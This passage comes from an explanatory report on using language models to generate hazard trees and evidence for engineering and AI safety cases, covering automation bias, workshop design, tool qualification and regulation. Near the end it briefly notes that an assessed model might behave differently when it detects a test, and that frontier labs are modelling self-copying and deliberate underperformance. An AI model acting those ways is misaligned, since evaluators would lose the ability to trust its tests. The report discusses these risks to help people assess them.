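Teams in the trial also seem to have anchored on the list they were given, developing the kinds of risk it contained. The human list began with hacks and data breaches, and privacy and security was the only category in which teams with that list found more risks than the others (1.5 against 1.0). The generated list included a chatbot that stops working under heavy use and one that connects poorly with existing systems. Teams with that list found an average of 3.5 risks involving system failures and limitations, while the others found none.

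One reason may be part-list cueing, in which seeing some items from a set can make related items harder to recall. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this effect as a cause of fixation. A team that has just read "the float switch sticks" and "the horn is broken" may find it harder to think of another way for the alarm to fail. This fits the car experiments, in which people underestimated the causes that a fault tree left out.

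Workshop participants may also show automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies of older automated systems in which users acted on incorrect advice and overlooked problems that the system failed to flag. Participants using a generated consequence tree could similarly accept false branches and overlook missing ones.

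Wrong advice can greatly reduce experts' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

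Other studies are more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four that didn't, experts did tasks from their own field, and the evidence of bias was much weaker in the other studies where experts did so. Many of the studies with clear bias used online workers who had little reason to check the AI's advice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, doctors' notes from consultations prepared with a chatbot couldn't be reliably told apart from notes from consultations without one, so the trial gave no sign that doctors simply adopted the chatbot's assessments.

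None of these studies tested engineers reviewing a consequence tree. They suggest that an electrician will probably catch a false branch about wiring, but might accept one about how burning fuel spreads. Missing branches are a bigger worry, because reviewers have no equivalent of the radiologists' image to check the tree against.

A starting list is therefore most useful for people who know little about the subject, or for a group that would otherwise stop at direct consequences. Seeing it early can do more harm to specialists who know the system, by anchoring them to its ideas. With a mixed group, the organizer can give the list to only half of the participants, then merge the results. This limits the anchoring to one half and shows the team what each half missed.

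### A workable session order

For a half-day session with specialists, the evidence supports something like this:

1. **Run the model beforehand and set its trees aside.** Give it the same description of the system as the participants receive, but none of their ideas, because it may repeat them. Book as much time as for a session without a model, since people will have to check its branches as well as write their own.
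2. **Have everyone list branches alone for 20 minutes.** At this point neither the model nor a confident colleague has suggested what belongs in the tree.
3. **Merge the lists and ask who else the system affects.** Adding stakeholders seems to have done more for novelty than the shape of the network did. The model can group the notes, a job that participants in Govers and colleagues' workshops were happy to give it, but someone should check that none have disappeared.
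4. **When ideas run out, ask for a hint.** "Electricity supply" tells the group where to look but leaves it to work out the branch. Do this at least an hour before the end, while people still have time to question the answer.
5. **Save a copy of the people's tree.** Without it, nobody can measure later what the model added or what it missed.
6. **Open the model's trees and check each new branch link by link.** Give each branch to the person who knows that part of the system, since experts seem less prone to automation bias in their own field. The organizer can mix in a few branches that are known to be false, and remove them afterwards. If the group accepts several of them, it needs to slow down and check the others again.
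7. **Cover the tree and spend the last 30 minutes looking for gaps.** Checking listed items can easily use up the whole session, so this search needs its own time. Ask which single event could disable several safeguards at once, and have people write down their answers before anyone speaks.

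## Generated trees as evidence in a safety case

After a workshop has reviewed a tree, the team may want to use it in a safety case, which argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A generated tree can help show that the team searched widely for hazards, but not that it found them all. The studies so far also give no good reason to let a model remove a hazard from the list.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

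A safety case is a structured argument backed by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the UK nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries now use it for cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI systems. The top claim is usually that the system is acceptably safe. Slides from a Software Certification Consortium meeting (2025) show the usual next step, which is to split that claim by hazard, subsystem or operating condition until evidence such as a test result can support each part.

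A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, where the defeater is unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes. The operator could respond by measuring the wind higher up or by limiting the claim to low flights.

People sometimes confuse defeaters with hazards. In a NASA review, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) point out that some published "defeaters" are failure conditions, such as a power failure, that a hazard analysis should already contain. In the fuel tank example, the power cut is a hazard, while the defeater is that nobody looked for a single cause that could disable several safeguards.

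### A fragment for the fuel tank

The tank's safety case could start like this:

- Top claim: the tank is safe enough to use at this site, with its present pump, alarm and staff.
- Claim A: the team has adequately identified the hazards.
- Claim B: working safeguards control each identified hazard.

The tree belongs under claim A. Claim B needs other evidence, such as tests of the alarm.

Suppose two engineers list 22 hazards before they see any generated tree. The model's pooled runs then add 18 items that aren't on their list, and the engineers settle each one:

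| Decision | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 7 | A contractor disconnects the horn and forgets to reconnect it |
| Merge with a listed hazard | 5 | "Sensor malfunction" is the stuck float switch |
| Reject, with a reason | 4 | A second pump keeps running, but the site has only one |
| Leave open | 2 | A driver connects to the wrong inlet; someone has to check the site |

The list now has 29 hazards and two open items. Next, an electrician and an operator who have seen neither list walk around the site with the wiring diagram and the maintenance log. They write down 12 hazards, 11 of which are already on the list. The twelfth is the power cut. The team adds it, but should also ask why both earlier searches missed it and then look for other shared causes.

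Even 12 matches out of 12 would have been weak evidence of completeness. If the 12 were a random sample of the hazards that such a search can find, the list could still lack up to 22% of those hazards, at 95% confidence. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives the rule of thumb that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The team would therefore need about 300 matches in a row to show that less than 1% were missing, and a fuel tank has far fewer hazards than that. There may also be hazards that no such search would find.

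Claim A should therefore state who on the team searched, which methods and documents they used, and what the last search added. A claim that nothing is missing is open to a defeater that nobody can remove. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example from a safety case for advanced AI, where the side claim "All residual risks identified" faces the defeater that continued use of AI agents may change employees' behavior in unforeseeable ways. The paper leaves this defeater open and notes that more evidence or better arguments can't resolve it.

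### Three uses that need different assurance

The same tree needs more support when more depends on it.

| Use | If the model is wrong | Assurance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest extra hazards | People waste time on false branches | A competent person checks each branch |
| Replace part of an expert analysis | A hazard may go unnoticed | Measured coverage on similar systems, plus a separate search |
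| Justify removing a hazard | People may take away a safeguard that they need | Independent evidence, such as a test, a calculation or a design fact |

In the fuel tank example, the engineers used the model for the first purpose. They had already done the full analysis, so a model that returned nothing useful would have left them with their own 22 hazards. (The order matters, since automation bias could weaken a search that starts from the generated list.)

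For the second use, evidence of past performance has to come from the same model version, the same prompts and similar plants. A good result on brake systems is weak evidence of how the model will perform on fuel tanks. None of the hazard-list studies covered earlier provides such evidence for a working plant.

Removing a hazard from the tree needs the strongest support because it leaves the system weaker. The fact that a site has only one pump is a good reason to reject a branch about a second pump, and anyone can check it. A model's statement that an event is "not credible" is only a reason to look for such a fact.

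Tan's case study of an aircraft wing part applies a similar rule to calculations. Some calculated stresses were within their limits, but the team hadn't met its own requirement for showing that the calculation was accurate enough, so the stress criteria went to an engineer for judgment instead of passing. A reassuring probability on a branch should also go to an expert for judgment if it hasn't been shown to be accurate enough.

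### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification means showing that a software tool is dependable enough for a particular job. In aviation, the standard DO-330 sets out how to do it. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a tool needs qualification when a company intends to rely on its output without fully verifying it by hand. Qualification is stricter for a tool that can put a mistake into the aircraft's software, such as a compiler, than for a testing tool, which can only fail to detect one.

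ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, has a similar rule for tools whose output nobody checks. The team considers whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected, and how likely the rest of the process is to catch it. The tool needs more evidence if the rest of the process is less likely to catch it.

*AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) argues that safety-critical industries already accept uncertified tools when qualified people verify the output within an approved process. This works when a model suggests hazards, since an engineer can check every branch in a generated tree. It works less well when the tree replaces an analysis, because verifying that no hazards are missing would mean doing the analysis again, which would remove most of the saving.

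Language models are also difficult to qualify because they change often. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verification tool, reports that DO-330 requires a document that specifies the tool's intended behavior and limits, a verification plan, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and controls that keep developers on the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification. A team that uses a hosted language model doesn't control the model's releases, and the provider may withdraw the version the team tested.

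The aviation rules are about software tools, so they apply to hazard lists only by analogy. A note in ISO 26262, quoted by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, lists FMEA and HAZOP as suitable methods for hazard identification. A team could use a model within either method but would still have to show that the method was carried out properly.

### The Fraunhofer workflow

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has built a hazard analysis tool called AS-PHALT that limits what the model does at each step. Fraunhofer IKS describes three phases:

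1. A safety engineer writes a short description of the system and its setting. The model drafts requirements for what the system should do, and the engineer corrects them before going on.
2. The model proposes hazards from the corrected description, guided by categories based on safety standards. The results come in a fixed format, so the engineer can quickly remove duplicates, flag irrelevant items and ask for another round.
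3. For each hazard that survives the review, the tool suggests ratings for severity, exposure, probability and how easily people could avoid the harm. It uses these to calculate a safety integrity level, which sets how dependable the safeguards must be.

A related tool also retrieves passages from safety documents and adds them to the prompt. The model writes a hypothetical answer, and the software searches for real text that resembles it. This could help when a short description of a machine shares few words with the relevant standard. It could also steer the search toward hazards the model included in its hypothetical answer.

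Fraunhofer IKS tested the approach on a limited manufacturing example in which people and robots work together. The resulting hazard list was better in quality and structure than one from an off-the-shelf model, and it took less expert effort than a traditional workshop. But it was less complete than a list made by experts alone. The workflow therefore suits a team that wants a good first draft, but a safety case would still need a separate search for missing hazards.

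The first checkpoint matters most, because the second phase is unlikely to include a power cut if the approved description leaves out the power supply. The third phase also needs care, since Wu and colleagues found that models often rated real car hazards as needing no special safety work.

### Linking branches to papers and incidents

A branch is more convincing if someone can point to research or a past event that supports it. Models are bad at supplying such references from memory. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. One third matched the title of a real paper, and only 14 had the author, year, venue and link all correct.

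LITMUS searches the web instead. It combines a use of AI and a type of risk into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in an in-car voice system". It splits this into smaller claims about parts of the system, retrieves documents for each one, and classifies each document as supporting or opposing the claim. If more than half of the smaller claims have support, LITMUS treats the risk as relevant. The user can read the sources on both sides.

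The researchers tested it on 200 risks from recorded AI incidents and 120 invented pairs in which the risk shouldn't apply. They put each claim in two ways, "X is a risk" and "X is not a risk":

| Method and wording | Real risks missed, out of 200 | False risks accepted, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 4 | 33 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 23 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, "is a risk" | 1 | 32 |
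| GPT-OSS-120B, "is not a risk" | 0 | 55 |

The counts don't support Tirupathi and colleagues' conclusion that LITMUS isn't sensitive to the wording. At least 41 of its 320 verdicts must have changed between the two wordings, compared with at least 24 for GPT-OSS-120B. With the first wording, LITMUS was no more accurate than the plain model, so its main advantage is that its sources are real. The 23 missed risks matter most for anyone who wants to remove a hazard, because when the claim was that a risk did not apply, LITMUS wrongly accepted it for more than one real risk in nine.

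One reason for such mistakes is that LITMUS counts a lack of evidence as evidence against the risk, so it can wrongly reject new hazards that few people have written about. It can also retrieve the wrong kind of evidence. In one case, the property company Zillow had closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions, but LITMUS found research on accurate house-price models and decided that this contradicted the risk. The researchers don't claim that LITMUS gives a complete list, and they recommend using it alongside experts who look for emerging hazards.

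People also disagree about what counts as support. Three experts reviewed 50 of the links between a risk and a text. LITMUS matched the majority answer 88.4% of the time, but any two experts agreed on average only 62% of the time about whether a text supported or contradicted the risk.

The system in *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) compares a new product with 2,034 past AI incidents. It compares them on eight features, such as the technology, the setting and the intended users, and on the wording of their descriptions. It returns the five closest incidents by default, shows which features match, and writes a scenario of how something similar could happen with the new product. For a griefbot, it might return a case in which a companion chatbot harmed a lonely user. The team would then decide whether the same thing could happen to a grieving user.

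A language model rated RiskLens's recommendations above those of a generic baseline in 86.2% of comparisons. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, assigned both the features and the relevance scores used to train RiskLens. This weakens the evidence, because the test partly measures whether two models agree about relevance. The 21 people who tried RiskLens suggested criteria missing from the original eight features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. RiskLens also recommends five incidents for every product, even a very unusual one for which none is relevant.

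A safety case should attach such sources to individual links, not to the whole branch, since an article about overloaded courts supports only the last step of the griefbot branch.

### What to record

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting defeaters. Most of them work equally well for branches. A team that uses a generated tree should keep:

- the model version, settings and date, every prompt, and the system description that the model received;
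- every run in full, including those that nobody used;
- every rejected branch, with the reason;
- who made each decision, what they know about the system, and any objections;
- the remaining risk after each safeguard, and what would reopen the decision.

Keeping every run shows whether a branch appeared in 19 of 20 runs or only one, and prevents a team from presenting its best run as typical. The saved text may also be the only record left once the provider retires the model.

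Rejected branches can become valid later. If the owners install a second pump, a branch in which a second pump keeps running becomes possible. Keeping the rejected branch with a note such as "reopen if the number of pumps changes" would prompt someone to restore it, whereas a deleted branch would have to be remembered. Gohar and colleagues also argue that rejected arguments can be as informative to an auditor as accepted ones.

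The model can label its own output to show reviewers where to look first. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues tells the model to give a confidence level and a reason for each item, flag anything it inferred, and mark every cited standard for checking. It also forbids the model from presenting the analysis as ready for certification. However, a model's "high confidence" rating isn't evidence that a branch is right.

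As Tan points out, a record that an authorized person accepted something, such as a signature, doesn't establish that it is correct. It helps to record what the person checked, for example "compared with wiring diagram, March 4", instead of only "approved".

### Models that search for defeaters

Researchers have also used models to challenge safety cases. Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using language models for safety arguments, six of them on generating defeaters. In one test, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. It fully identified more than half of those that people had found. The examples in such tests came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have reproduced some answers from that data. Most of the examples were also small and academic. Graydon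 and Lehman concluded in May 2025 that no study had shown that the approach works for full safety arguments.

Judging the output is difficult too. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analyzed 171 defeaters that a language model had written in an earlier study for a car's cruise control and for the collider's protection system. One was that the collider relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss. Two safety experts had rated how well each defeater stated the flaw, its place in the argument and the reason it mattered. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement.

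Agreement was lowest for the reasons in the cruise control case, where the two experts gave the same rating to 42 of 75, about what chance would produce. One expert's approval is therefore a poor predictor of another's. The low agreement doesn't mean the two held opposite views, since both gave most reasons the top rating.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to do the rating, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84. They trained it on defeaters on which the two experts had agreed, which are probably the easier ones. The software also uses only the text, so it can recognize a well-written defeater but can't check whether the collider has only one monitor.

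A team can still use a model to suggest defeaters and have a person decide which ones matter. Graydon and Lehman propose comparing a group that uses a model with a group that uses a printed checklist of common defeaters, but nobody seems to have done this. If the checklist works as well, it would be the better choice because it is cheaper and doesn't change when a new model is released.

### When one model family does every job

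A model that misinterprets a system can repeat the mistake when it reviews its own work. In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024) asked Microsoft Copilot for a fault tree of a system that needs two of its three components to work. The system fails when any two components fail, so the tree should have three minimal cut sets, but Copilot gave only two. When they later submitted the same tree for review, Copilot found no error. It identified the missing pair only after they added the word "any" to the description.

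If each component independently fails one time in 100, the missing pair lowers the calculated chance of system failure from about 0.0003 to 0.0002. Newer models got these examples right at the first attempt, according to a note in the paper, but the same problem can still occur in harder cases. Suppose a generator and a reviewer each miss 20% of hazards. Both will miss 4% of hazards if their gaps are independent, but 20% if their gaps are the same, because the reviewer then catches nothing the generator missed.

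A reviewer model from another company may reduce this overlap, but Tan cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between large models from different companies. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked it against known answers.

The problem is worse when the system being assessed is an AI model from the same family. If its training left it unable to recognize a certain kind of harmful request, that gap could affect its behavior, the hazard list and the review of the list. A safety case could then cite three pieces of evidence that all depend on the same flaw. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists a similar defeater for two claims that rely on the same evaluation method to show what a model is unable to do. The model being assessed might also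 behave differently when it detects a test.

The team should therefore show the tree's sources as well as its branches. They can do this by noting which model, document and expert the evidence for each claim came from. If the same source appears under every part of claim A, the next search should use a different one, such as incident records, ordinary software that calculates the cut sets, or a specialist who hasn't seen the tree.

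### What the rules for advanced AI require

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's code of practice that applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, and the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show they comply with the law in other ways. The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026.

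A company that signs the code agrees to compile a list of possible large-scale risks from its model, using sources such as incident records and information about similar models. Four risks must always be on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior.

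The company then develops scenarios for each risk, models how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. Suggested sources include literature reviews, incident databases, expert panels and community consultations. A generated tree could help with the list of risks and the scenarios, but the company would still have to justify the result.

The code asks for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what the term means. A company therefore can't show that it meets this requirement by using the newest model to generate its trees. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the classical methods assume people can specify most failure modes in advance, which is much harder for a general-purpose model than for a pump.

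Before release, the company has to give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. These conditions are in effect defeaters. The report must also describe any use of the model in developing, overseeing or evaluating models, which could reveal that a model helped to assess itself. The company has to keep descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years, and track key decisions in the risk assessment. These record-keeping requirements don't mention prompts or rejected branches, but a company would need both to explain why it dropped a generated risk.

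Company frameworks are less specific about method. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, refers to structured processes for identifying risks and developing scenarios and threat models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and external review of them. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers. Outside reviewers could look for missing branches in a generated tree, especially if they write their own list before reading it.

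When a company moves a hazard out of its framework, it can look as if the hazard has been dropped. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the company's main framework for severe risks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A safety case should record such a move and state where the hazard is now handled. The EU code still lists manipulation, whatever a company's own framework covers.

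The same update listed several areas for which OpenAI was still developing threat models, including models that copy themselves and models that deliberately underperform. A team discloses the same kind of gap when it marks a branch of a consequence tree "not analyzed".

### The case for wider use

Safety cases go out of date, and generated trees could save the most work in updating them. The EU code requires a new report when a model's abilities or uses change materially, after a serious incident, and, for a company's most capable models, at least every six months in most cases. RiskLens adds new incidents every month without retraining. A team could rerun its tree after each change to the plant, whereas holding a full expert workshop each time would be too expensive.

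Models may also make it affordable to check arguments that would otherwise go unchecked. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, expects the burden of proof to shift. Engineers now have to justify using AI, but they may later have to justify not using it. For suggesting hazards, that shift would be reasonable if a few dollars' worth of model runs regularly found serious ones that experts had missed.

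Graydon and Lehman doubt that the savings will be large, because the thinking is the hard part of a safety case and typing is a small part of the work. Supervising a model also differs from doing the analysis, and nobody knows how well safety engineers do it. If a monthly rerun returned 110 branches and each took five minutes to check, the team would spend about nine hours a month checking them.

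Checking only the new branches would reduce this, but a tree can change for reasons unrelated to the plant. When the provider has released a new model version, the team should first run that version several times on the old description. Any differences from the saved trees come from the model or from chance. The team can then run the same version on the new description and give the engineers the branches that appeared or disappeared because the plant changed.
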